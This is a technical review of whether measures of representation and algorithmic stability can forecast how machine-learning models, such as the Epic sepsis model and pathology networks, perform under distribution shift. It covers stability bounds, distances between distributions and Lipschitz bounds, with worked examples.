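# Representation stability as a predictor of out-of-distribution behaviour in deployed models

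## What is forecast and what kinds of stability are measured

Representation stability is how little a neural network's internal activations, or the distances between them, change under a stated perturbation. Researchers have proposed it and related measures as early warnings of failure. A machine-learning model learns from one body of data and is then used on another, and its accuracy on held-out examples from the first often overstates its accuracy on the second. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). The idea behind the measures is that a model that is stable under small perturbations before deployment may also be stable when its inputs change in deployment.

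The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented case of the gap. The US electronic health records supplier Epic Systems released it in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Such models are usually scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies of 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, with single sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that at one academic centre the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while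 raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

The change of hospital may not explain all of that gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suspect limited generalisability, but also the use of antibiotics as a predictor and development labels that did not match a clinical definition of sepsis. A neural network for screening retinal photographs also had several problems. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* reports internal AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 and an accuracy of 64.7% on 68 cases in a clinic. However, the training and test sets had included photographs of the same patients. When the developers split the data by patient, macro-F1, a summary of accuracy across diseases, fell from 0.931 to 0.623 without any data from a new clinic. A drop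 caused by a flawed test is not evidence against a stability measure that failed to predict it.

Even so, models often perform worse on external data. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% lost accuracy on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUROC.

### Kinds of shift

The source is the distribution a model was trained on, and the target is the distribution it is used on. Each is a joint distribution over inputs X and correct labels Y, and it factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X). P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X) is the rule from input to label, which may be probabilistic.

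Covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y | X). For example, a new scanner alters the brightness of every image without changing the diagnoses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems (2025)* illustrates it with samples drifting closer to a fixed boundary between two classes.

Concept shift changes P(Y | X). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, though they were not studying deployment at a new site. They used three official definitions of sepsis to label 198,494 hospital encounters, all scored by one locally trained version of Epic's second sepsis model. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition used in training, 0.94 under the definition for hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under the definition for public-health surveillance. Changing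 the definition can therefore raise or lower the AUROC. Because the inputs and the model's outputs were identical in all three cases, no measurement of how far either moves could have distinguished the cases.

Label shift changes how common each class is, while the inputs typical of each class stay the same. In the retinal study, normal cases made up about 21% of the internal test set and 51% of the clinic's patients. New classes are those absent from the training data, so a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot identify them correctly. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection (2025)* calls their arrival semantic shift.

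Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of groups that were all present in the source. The danger is that a model may rely on shortcut features, which predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words tend to go with the label "contradiction". A model that relies on those words does well until it is tested on many pairs that contain negation but no contradiction. Benchmarks for this kind of shift therefore report accuracy on the group where the model does worst, as well as the average. A model that relies on a shortcut can also stay confident when it is wrong, and it may look very stable under any perturbation that leaves the shortcut intact.

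Real deployments mix these kinds. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals cancelled elective surgery, the remaining patients were sicker, and some had a disease absent from all earlier records. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Patient numbers fell by 35%, while daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The study did not measure accuracy, so the alerts may have been correct.

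The pandemic also exposes a gap in the definitions. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that source data determine P(Y | X) only for inputs that the source can produce. Records from before 2020 could not be used to estimate how likely sepsis was in a patient with COVID-19, so there was no earlier probability to compare with the new one, and the usual formula for concept shift can take any value for such patients. Chen and Xia instead pair target inputs with nearby source inputs and compare the labels across each pair. This requires labelled data from both the source and the target, which someone assessing a model before deployment rarely has.

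The dominant kind of shift seems to depend on the type of data. Yu and colleagues report that covariate shift is the main kind in images and text, whereas concept shift is common in tabular data, probably because the tables omit relevant variables.

### Representations and linear probes

A neural network computes its answer in layers. The representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations there, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The distance between two of these vectors measures how similar the two inputs are in the form that later layers receive.

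A linear probe tests what information a representation contains. The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled inputs through it, and trains a linear classifier (often logistic regression) to predict the labels from the resulting vectors alone. If the probe predicts a property well on inputs it has not seen, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover that property.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, probed ten networks pre-trained on microscope images of tissue. Their 2,000 image patches covered five cancer types and five medical centres. In the network Phikon-v2, logistic regression identified the cancer type with an accuracy of 0.83 and the centre with 0.993. Staining and equipment differ between laboratories, and the representation had kept the difference.

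They also looked at distances. For every patch they found the 50 nearest neighbours and computed a robustness index:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

with both counts summed over all patches. Only one network, Virchow2, came out above 1, at 1.2; Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. The errors followed the same pattern. When a nearest-neighbour classifier picked the wrong cancer, chance alone would have put a fifth of the misleading neighbours in the patch's own centre. For the closest such neighbours in Phikon-v2 the share was over 95%.

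A probe can show that information is available in a network, but not that a classifier built on the network will use it. *Do Center Biases Propagate? (2026)* tests whether classifiers do so by increasing the correlation between medical centre and label. Accuracy fell in most configurations as the correlation increased, though CONCH and KEEP, two networks trained on images together with text, held up well on a breast-cancer dataset. The harm a representation does therefore depends partly on the data later used to train a classifier on it.

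### Five things to perturb

"Stability" has no meaning until one says what changes and what is supposed to stay put. Five perturbations recur in the literature.

| Perturbed | Held fixed | What may move | Name of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (noise, rotation, a different stain) | Trained model | Representations, distances between them, or predicted labels | Representation stability; for labels, prediction invariance or neighbourhood smoothness |
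| Weights | Training data | Training loss | Sharpness (a flat minimum has low sharpness) |
| Training data (one example removed or replaced) | Learning algorithm | Loss of the learned model on a given example | Algorithmic stability, of which uniform stability is a strict form |
| Random seed (initial weights, order of training batches) | Training data and settings | Predictions of the resulting models | Seed agreement |
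| Whole data distribution | Trained model | Average error, or the sign of an estimated parameter | Distributional stability: the size of the smallest shift that does the damage |

Neighbourhood smoothness is the easiest measure to compute by hand. It is the fraction of an image's altered copies that get the most frequent predicted label. If 18 of 20 copies get that label, the smoothness at that image is 0.9.

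Unlike the other measures, distributional stability starts with an error rate that the assessor considers unacceptable and finds the smallest shift that could produce it. Yu and colleagues consider this an advantage over methods that fix the size of the shift and report the worst loss, because engineers usually know what error they can tolerate but rarely know how large the shift will be.

The kinds of stability in these rows also differ in who can measure them. Changing the seed or the training data requires retraining, which a hospital with a finished commercial product cannot do. The hospital can perturb inputs and observe the scores, but it would need the vendor's cooperation to see representations or perturb weights. Stability of one kind also does not establish stability of another. For example, two runs with different seeds may agree on nearly every input because both learned the same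 shortcut.

High stability is not enough by itself, since a network that maps every image to the same vector has perfectly stable representations but is useless. Researchers need to report accuracy on source data alongside any stability measurement, and to state which perturbation they used and how large it was.

Some papers use "stability" to describe the training run. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) briefly raised the learning rate during training. One reinforcement-learning method collapsed permanently while two others continued training, although all three had performed comparably until then. This kind of stability affects whether training produces a usable model, but doesn't directly concern how the finished model behaves on new inputs.

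### Three forecasts

A stability measure might forecast how far accuracy will fall, which of several models will do better, or which behaviour will appear. People often treat evidence that a measure can forecast one of these as evidence that it can forecast the others.

The size of the fall in performance is the hardest thing to predict, and it is usually what a buyer wants to know. For the original sepsis model, a forecaster would have had to predict 0.54 at one hospital and 0.72 at another. Patel and colleagues attribute 99.7% of the variation between sites to real differences rather than chance, so the pooled average of 0.65 is a poor guide to any particular hospital.

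A forecast can rank two models correctly without predicting how well either will perform. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues tested both versions of the sepsis model at four health systems. Version 2 performed better at all four, but its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and version 1's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Each site had tuned version 2 on its own past records, an advantage version 1 did not have. A forecaster could have picked the better version at every site and still been badly wrong about how well it would perform.

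Models with equal scores can behave differently. Patel and colleagues compare two studies of the original model at the same alert threshold, with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.62. In one study, 12% of alerts were correct, and in the other, 8% were. For the pathology networks, there was a hint in the representation that mistakes would tend to follow the medical centre, which is useful to know even without an estimate of how many mistakes there will be.

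### Three levels of access

What an assessor can compute depends on what the target has already supplied.

When only source data is available, there is no information about the target. Every measure in the table has a version that works in this setting, called a source-only measure. Yu and colleagues consider this setting the most challenging.

With unlabelled target data, the assessor has inputs but no correct answers. One example is a diagnostic system trained on patients from Beijing and Shanghai and intended for hospitals in Guangzhou, which can send images without diagnoses. The assessor can then check how confident the model is on those images, or how often two copies trained with different random seeds agree. Seed agreement is therefore a source-only measure when computed on source images, but it needs unlabelled target data when computed on the Guangzhou images.

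With a few labelled target examples, the assessor can measure accuracy directly, but the small sample makes the estimate imprecise. In the retinal study, accuracy on 68 clinic cases was 64.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 76%. A silent trial can provide a larger sample. Dutta and colleagues ran their model on patients for more than five months without showing clinicians the results, so they had outcomes for every encounter before anyone acted on a prediction.

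The levels are easy to confuse. Yu and colleagues describe how developers gain accuracy on an OOD benchmark when they tune settings on its test data, because information leaks from the test data into the model. A stability measure has the same defect if someone chose its perturbation size by looking at target accuracy, and it no longer counts as source-only.

### Distances between distributions and scores for predictors

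Three distances between a source P and a target Q recur in the theory:

- Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event.
- Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(Q‖P), is the average under Q of log(q/p), where q and p are the two densities; it is infinite if Q allows something that P rules out.
- Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn P into Q.

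In the retinal study, normal cases make up 21% of the source and 51% of the target. The total variation distance between the two label distributions is 0.30. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from source to target, D(Q‖P), is about 0.22 in natural-log units, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.30 if the two labels (normal and not normal) are one unit apart. If the target includes a type of patient absent from the source, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance stays finite if the new patients are a finite distance from the old ones.

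Four scores describe how well a measure predicts:

- Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that the measure orders correctly, minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by all pairs.
- Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of values.
- R-squared is the share of the variation in target accuracy that a fitted line or curve accounts for.
- AUROC, applied to a predictor of failure, is the probability that a random failing case gets a higher warning score than a random sound one.

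Five models form ten pairs, so a measure that orders eight pairs correctly has a tau of 0.6. Tau and rho depend only on rankings, so tau can be 1 even when every model loses 30 points of accuracy. A high R-squared on one target does not guarantee that the same line will fit the next.

A stability measure also has to improve on what ID accuracy and training-set size already predict. Yu and colleagues note that larger networks with more training tend to do better on both source and target data, so a measure that merely tracks ID accuracy will correlate with OOD accuracy without improving the forecast. Training-set size can confound the result in the same way. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench (2025)* cites a comparison of 20 pathology networks in which robustness to the medical centre had a correlation of 0.692 with the amount of training data.

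## Bounds from the stability of the learning algorithm

A bound is a proved ceiling on a model's error, so it is the strongest forecast a stability measure could support. The oldest stability bounds concern the learning algorithm rather than the trained model. If replacing one training example hardly changes the trained model, the model cannot depend heavily on any single example, and its error on the training data should be close to its error on new in-distribution data.

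### Uniform stability

Let S be a training set of n examples and A_S the model that algorithm A learns from it. The loss ℓ(A_S, z) is a number that grows as the model's prediction on an example z gets worse. Let S′ be the same training set with one example replaced. An algorithm has uniform stability ε if

|ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_S′, z)| ≤ ε

for every training set, every replacement and every z. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced the idea in 2002. They removed an example instead of replacing it, which changes the constant by a factor of at most two. For algorithms with random elements, such as the order of training batches, *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) averages the loss over the randomness before comparing. Two runs with different seeds can therefore disagree on many inputs without raising ε.

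The generalisation gap is the average loss on new ID examples minus the average loss on the training set. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, give a short proof that its expected value is at most ε. Take a training example z and a fresh example z′ from the same distribution, put z′ in the training set in place of z, and retrain. Nothing distinguished the two examples beforehand, so the retrained model's expected loss on z′ equals the original model's expected loss on z. The expected gap is therefore an average of terms of the form

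ℓ(A_S, z′) − ℓ(A_S′, z′).

The two losses in each term are on the same example, and the two models' training sets differ by only one example, so no term can exceed ε.

The swap works only because z and z′ come from the same distribution. If z′ came from the target distribution, the two expected losses could differ by any amount, and a small ε would no longer imply a small gap.

### The 2002 bound and a worked example

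The expected gap is an average over all the training sets that might have been drawn, whereas an assessor has one model from one training set. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore proved a second result. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ ε · (1 + √(2n ln(1/δ))) + M · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where M is the range of the loss. The proof adds one step to the swap. Replacing a single training example moves the gap by at most 2ε + M/n, and McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far a quantity with that property can stray from its average. As *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (2026) notes, the ceiling falls to zero with more data if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If ε shrank only as 1/√n, the first term would level off instead.

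Regularised learning meets the 1/n condition. The algorithm minimises the average training loss plus λ times the squared size of the model, which keeps the model small whatever the data. For kernel methods, which predict from a measure of similarity between inputs, and a convex loss,

ε ≤ L²κ² / (λn).

L limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction, and κ² is the greatest similarity that any input has to itself.

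If L, κ, M and λ are all 1, with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, then ε is 0.0001. The first term of the bound is about 0.025 and the second about 0.012, so the gap is at most about 0.037. If the average training loss is 0.05, the average loss on new ID data is at most about 0.087.

The result depends heavily on λ. Lowering λ to 0.1 raises the bound to 0.26, and lowering it to 0.01 raises the bound to about 2.5, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. Raising λ tightens the bound but usually increases the training loss, which the bound does not limit. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue more generally, in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, that theory can rule out overfitting or underfitting, but apparently not both.

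*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) restates a weaker version of the bound, which depends on 1/δ instead of log(1/δ). In the same example, the weaker version gives 0.084. At 99.9% confidence it gives 0.59, while the stronger version gives 0.056, so the difference matters most when an assessor wants near-certainty.

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example or small batch. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer analysed its stability in 2016. For a smooth convex loss and small enough steps,

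ε ≤ (2L²/n) · (sum of the step sizes).

A replaced example matters only on the steps that use it. On every other step, the two training runs make the same kind of update, which does not push their weights further apart if the loss is convex. With L = 1, 10,000 examples and a step size of 0.01, one pass through the data gives an ε of 0.02, so by their theorem, which *PRBench* (2025) restates, the expected gap is below 0.02. After 50 passes the bound is 1, which is the whole range of the loss. Deep networks do not have convex losses, so this formula does not apply to them as it stands.

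### Average-case forms of stability

Uniform stability takes the worst case over everything, including training sets and test examples that would almost never occur. Two weaker forms replace some of the worst cases with averages:

- Data-dependent uniform stability averages the change in loss over training sets from the source, but keeps the worst replacement and the worst test example.
- On-average stability also averages over the replacement and uses that same fresh example as the test example. This is exactly the quantity in the swap argument, so it is enough to limit the expected gap.

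Removing a training example can change the loss far more in the worst case than on average. *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability* (Deng, He and Su, 2021) estimates how much the loss on one image changes when another image is removed from the training set. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and an 18-layer network with all but its last layer already trained. Retraining once for each image would have taken too much computation, so they approximated the effect from the curvature of the loss. The largest change for any pair of images was 3.05. Averaged over test images, the largest effect of removing any one training image was 0.02, which is 153 times smaller. Removing an image of a plane changed the loss on other planes about seven times as much as the loss on cats.

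Deng and colleagues proved a bound that uses the smaller kind of figure and keeps the logarithmic dependence on δ. But 0.02 is still 200 times the ε in the worked example. They leave open how to make the bound useful for deep networks.

On-average stability can also be misleading when the distribution changes, because it gives almost no weight to regions far from any data, and a target distribution may give them a lot. On a synthetic dataset, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker found that the test example where the loss was least stable usually lay in such a region.

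### Certified bounds for neural networks

No formula gives a useful ε for most networks. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker instead compute a bound on it using Abstract Gradient Training, which tracks an interval for each weight during training. At every step, the interval contains every value the weight could have taken if up to k training examples had been different. Passing a test example through the network with these intervals gives a highest and a lowest possible loss. The difference between these losses is a proven bound on stability at that example.

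This limit applies near one particular training set, but the expected gap is an average over all training sets. They therefore certify several values of k, discount each training set according to how many of its examples differ from the observed one, and multiply the result by a correction factor. With their default discount and 95% confidence, the factor is about 3.9 for any n.

Most of their tests on real data used 500 training examples and one hidden layer of 16 units. The tasks included telling odd from even handwritten digits, animals from vehicles in photographs, and hate speech from other tweets. For the last two, they trained the small network on features from a larger frozen model, such as the language model Gemma-4-E2B. They report bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier bounds with valid proofs. Computing limits for 100 values of k took between 2 and 3.5 seconds.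 Adding layers loosened the bounds because the intervals widen at each layer.

Sampling error limits how low these figures can go. The method estimates the average width of the loss interval on held-out data and adds a margin. With 1,000 held-out examples, the default discount and 95% confidence at both stages, the margin and the correction factor alone keep the bound above about 3% of the loss range. With 500 examples, the number used in the hate-speech tests, the minimum is about 7%.

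The alternative is to estimate the stability constants numerically, without proof. In the paper's tests on synthetic data, one such estimate consistently fell below the true gap, so it was not an upper bound. The paper's own main result bounds the expected gap. The version for a single trained model is much looser. With 500 examples, it multiplies the largest possible change in loss, over all training sets, by about 56.

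### Adding a shifted target

Uniform stability bounds the change in loss at every example z, including those that occur only in the target distribution. Replacing one training example therefore hardly changes the loss on target inputs. However, that loss may already be high, in which case retraining on slightly different source data will leave it high.

For a loss between 0 and 1, moving from the source distribution to the target raises the average loss by at most the total variation distance between them. If the distance is 0.2, the upper bound in the worked example rises from 0.087 to 0.287. The error rate can rise by the full 0.2 if the target moves a fifth of the total probability from cases the model gets right to cases it gets wrong. This can happen even with an algorithm that returns the same classifier for every training set and so has an ε of 0. Using a hundred times more training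 data would reduce the 0.037 in the example to 0.0037 but would not change the 0.2.

A distance of 0.2 is not extreme, because in the retinal study the change in the share of normal cases alone makes the distance at least 0.30.

#### Information-theoretic bounds

Another family of bounds measures stability by mutual information, which is how much the trained model reveals about a training example. It is zero if the two are independent. Work by Russo and Zou and by Xu and Raginsky, which *On the Generalization for Transfer Learning* (2022) describes, used it to limit the ID gap. *Information-theoretic analysis for transfer learning* (2020) then added the Kullback-Leibler divergence between source and target. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning*, give the general formula. For a model trained only on source data, with a loss between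 0 and 1, it becomes

expected target loss − expected training loss ≤ average over i of √((I_i + D(P‖Q)) / 2),

where I_i is the mutual information between the model and training example i, P is the source and Q is the target.

If 80% of target cases follow the source distribution and 20% are of a new type, the total variation distance is 0.2 and D(P‖Q) is about 0.22. Lowering I_i from 0.01 to zero then lowers the ceiling only from 0.341 to 0.334, whereas without the shift the ceiling would fall from 0.071 to zero. Because both terms are under one square root, greater stability lowers the ceiling very little once the shift is large.

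The divergence here runs from target to source, the reverse of D(Q‖P), so it is infinite if the source contains cases that the target lacks, while new cases in the target leave it finite. For example, a hospital that treats only adults would be infinitely far from a source that includes children, even though its patients present nothing new to the model. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on Transfer Generalization Gap Based on Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2020) points out this problem and adds that the divergence can also be infinite when the input fully determines the label. The paper instead uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

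#### Error stability across source domains

Training data often come from several domains, such as hospitals. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, defines error stability β as the most that a model's average loss changes when data from one source domain are replaced by data from another. The model stays fixed throughout, so β does not measure how the algorithm responds to its training data. (Kearns and Ron had used the same name in 1999 for a different property of algorithms.) With E source domains of N examples each, the stated bound is

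target loss − training loss ≤ β · √(ln(1/δ) / 2EN) + 2√2 · M · d,

where d is the average, over all pairs of a source and a target domain, of the square root of their Jensen-Shannon divergence.

The first term appears to be wrong. The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality but rescales a quantity that is already an average. Applying the inequality as the paper states it gives a term EN times larger. With five domains of 200 examples, a β of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the first term is then 0.39 instead of 0.0004. The second term doesn't depend on this step, but it is large. For the target with 20% new cases and a single source domain, it is 0.77, although the loss can rise by at most 0.2. Zheng also acknowledges that nothing can be done about this term during training, when the target is unavailable.

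#### Which terms an assessor can compute

| Term | What computing it requires | Available from source data alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | The model and its training data | Yes |
| Uniform stability ε | A formula or a certificate | Yes for regularised kernel methods and convex losses; for networks, so far only small ones |
| Mutual information | The distribution of models over many possible training sets | Only through an upper limit derived for the particular algorithm |
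| Change in loss between observed source domains | Labelled data from several domains | Yes |
| Distance between source and target inputs | Unlabelled target data | No |
| Distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels | Labelled target data | No |

Older bounds have the same difficulty. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates 24 groups of results, and 16 contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. In the best-known of these bounds, that term is the lowest combined error a single model can achieve on the source and target, which depends on target labels. Two groups use algorithmic stability and have no such term, but they concern models that learn from labelled target examples. Bounds based on Wasserstein distance also need information about the target.

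An assessor with only source data can therefore compute at most the in-distribution part of these bounds. The rest requires assuming a size for the shift, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption.

### When stable retraining forces a particular geometry

The bounds above allow for the worst target at a given distance. Restricting the kind of shift can give a much stronger result. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) considers new combinations of familiar concepts, such as a person on a cat when the training images show only cats on people. It connects an algorithm's stability under changes to its training data with the stability of representations.

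They describe each input by k concepts, such as shape and colour. A fixed network turns the input into a representation, and a linear classifier for each concept learns from some of the possible combinations. They then impose three requirements:

- Divisibility: the classifiers have room for every combination of concept values.
- Transferability: classifiers trained on any permitted subset of combinations are correct on all combinations.
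- Stability: classifiers trained on any two permitted subsets give identical probabilities for every input.

The third requirement is a form of algorithmic stability, but it is much stricter than requiring a small ε, because the predictions must stay exactly the same even under large changes to the training set.

If all three hold, the representation must be a sum of one vector per concept, with the directions for different concepts at right angles. Changing a square to a circle then moves the representation by the same vector whatever the colour, and leaves the colour classifier's score unchanged. The distance between a square and a circle is therefore the same for every colour, which is representation stability in the sense of distances.

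A small example shows why. A dataset has a red square at (0, 0), a red circle at (2, 0), a blue square at (0, 1) and a blue circle at (2, 1). Gradient descent on the logistic loss, if it runs long enough, approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. For a shape classifier trained on any three of the four points, that boundary is the line x = 1. If the blue circle is at (3, 1) instead, training without it still puts the boundary at x = 1, but training without the red circle puts it at x = 1.5. The first classifier would label an input at x = 1.2 a circle, and the second would label it a square.

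The general proof extends this idea using training sets that each contain one central combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. For a given concept, exactly one example in each set has the minority value, and that example must lie on the margin. Every combination is the minority example in some set, and stability requires the same boundary for all sets, so every combination lies on the margin. The shortest line between the two classes therefore joins examples that differ only in that concept, which gives the constant vector and the right angles.

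The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The network that computes the representation stays fixed, and only the linear classifiers are retrained.
- Every concept has two values.
- Training reaches the widest-margin boundary.
- Transfer is perfect and the probabilities agree exactly.
- The permitted subsets are either all those with one more than half of the combinations, or all those with a central combination and its k neighbours.

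In real systems the network itself usually learns from one dataset, and Uselis and colleagues list this among the limitations.

Conversely, a representation with this geometry is enough for compositional generalisation under the same conditions. Ten binary concepts have 1,024 combinations, and classifiers trained on a suitable 11 would be right on all of them. If the combinations within each set are weighted equally, the total variation distance between the 11 and the full 1,024 is about 0.99. A bound based on that distance would be uninformative, even though the error would not rise at all.

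Existing vision models have this geometry only in part. Uselis and colleagues tested the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of pre-trained image networks on datasets of controlled concept combinations. A sum of one vector per concept explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the representation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.09 to 0.12, where zero is a right angle, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

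They also trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on combinations the probes had not seen. Networks closer to the predicted geometry were more accurate in this test on all three datasets. The theorem describes only perfect generalisation, so it does not establish this pattern, and better networks may simply score higher on both geometry and accuracy. Computing the geometry score also required images from across the whole grid of combinations, so an assessor whose source data lack some combinations would first have to obtain or generate images of them.

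## Bounds from smooth representations and flat minima, and what no bound can give

Total variation distance treats a slightly brighter image as entirely new. If a new scanner brightens every image a little, the distance between the old and new images can reach its maximum of 1, even though a good model's answers barely change. The Wasserstein distance stays small because it measures how much the images changed. It can give a bound on the error if the model is smooth, meaning that similar inputs produce similar outputs.

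### The Lipschitz bound

A function f is Lipschitz with constant K if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · distance(x, x′)

for every pair of inputs. K is a worst-case measure of stability under input perturbations.

Let g(x) be the model's expected loss on input x, averaged over the labels that x can have. Covariate shift leaves g unchanged, since neither the model nor the labelling rule changes. The Wasserstein distance W comes from pairing source inputs with target inputs so that the average distance within a pair is as small as possible. If g is Lipschitz with constant K, the loss changes across each pair by at most K times the distance between the two inputs. Averaging over the pairs gives

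target loss ≤ source loss + K · W.

If K is 5 and W is 0.03, the loss can rise by at most 0.15, so a source loss of 0.05 means a target loss of at most 0.20. If the labelling rule also changes, the bound needs another term, the average change in g at target inputs. For a loss between 0 and 1, relabelling a tenth of the target cases can add 0.10 to the bound, raising it to 0.30.

K depends on the labels as well as the model. Where the correct label switches abruptly between two nearby inputs, a smooth model must do badly on at least one of them, and g jumps. The error rate also jumps, because each answer is either right or wrong. With two classes, an assessor can instead use a loss equal to the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the label (0 or 1). A wrong answer then has a loss of at least 0.5, so the error rate is at most twice the average loss. An upper bound of 0.20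 on the average loss still allows 40% of the answers to be wrong.

In *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026) separate changes in how common each class is from changes in the features of each class. Their class-frequency term multiplies the size of each class's change in frequency by the source loss on that class, then sums the results. In the retinal study, the share of normal cases was 0.30 higher in the clinic. If the loss were 0.05 on normal cases and 0.20 on the others, the term would be 0.075, even though the average loss would fall by 0.045 because the clinic has more of the easy cases. They also replace the feature term with one that developers can reduce during training. But the replacement includes the diameter of the feature space, which no Wasserstein distance within that space can exceed. The replacement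 may help in training, but as a forecast it is never better than assuming the largest possible feature shift.

### Why the constant is too large for deep networks

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard, so researchers usually multiply upper bounds on the constants of its layers. Twelve layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 4,096. With a W of 0.03, this allows the loss to rise by up to about 123, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The network's true constant may be much smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most.

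In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained two small image classifiers that both reached 45% accuracy, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy when the researchers altered images to cause mistakes, so the bound had some value for that kind of perturbation.

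They also trained language models with 145 million parameters. A model with a bound below 10 was 21% accurate on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the bound to 10^264. The network's actual behaviour was far less extreme than that bound allows. On one batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

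A standard transformer may have no finite Lipschitz constant. Dot-product self-attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in a text, is not Lipschitz when its inputs can be arbitrarily large (*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, 2026).

One way to avoid this problem is to treat the representation as the input and apply the bound only to the final classifier. Chen and Xia calculate the constant for a linear layer followed by softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The constant is the largest distance between any two classes' weight vectors, divided by about 2.83. If that distance is 10, the constant is about 3.5.

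The instability of the earlier layers then appears in the distance between source and target representations. That distance means little without the constant, because halving every representation and doubling the classifier's weights halves the distance without changing any prediction. Measuring the distance also requires target inputs. An assessor without them could simulate a new scanner on source images and measure how far the representations move, but the result would apply only to shifts that resemble the simulation.

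### Estimating covariate and concept shift

Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, proposed a version of the bound that can be estimated from samples, with an algorithm called DataShifts. Their 2026 paper keeps the same bound and tests it more widely:

target loss ≤ source loss + L_h · L′ · S_cov + L · S_cpt.

L_h is the model's Lipschitz constant. L′ and L bound how fast the loss changes with the prediction and the label, respectively, and both are 1 for absolute loss.

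S_cov, the covariate shift, is an entropic optimal transport cost, which is the Wasserstein distance with a penalty of strength β for pairings that depart from random pairing. The penalty makes the best pairing unique and easier to compute. S_cpt, the concept shift, is the average distance between the label distributions of the paired inputs. Because paired inputs can differ, S_cpt can be positive even if the labelling rule has not changed. For example, if the target has more abnormal photographs than the source, some abnormal target photographs must pair with normal source photographs.

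Estimating S_cov requires only unlabelled inputs from both distributions, but the obvious estimate is too high when inputs have many dimensions, because two samples from the same distribution can look far apart. With d dimensions, halving this bias takes about 2^d times as much data, which is about a million times as much for 20 dimensions. Chen and Xia therefore split each sample in half and use the distance between its halves to correct the distance between source and target.

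S_cpt requires labels from both distributions, and noisy labels inflate the estimate. In a synthetic test with a true concept shift of 1.0, the estimate was 0.14 too high when the labels had a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1.45 too high when the standard deviation was 2.

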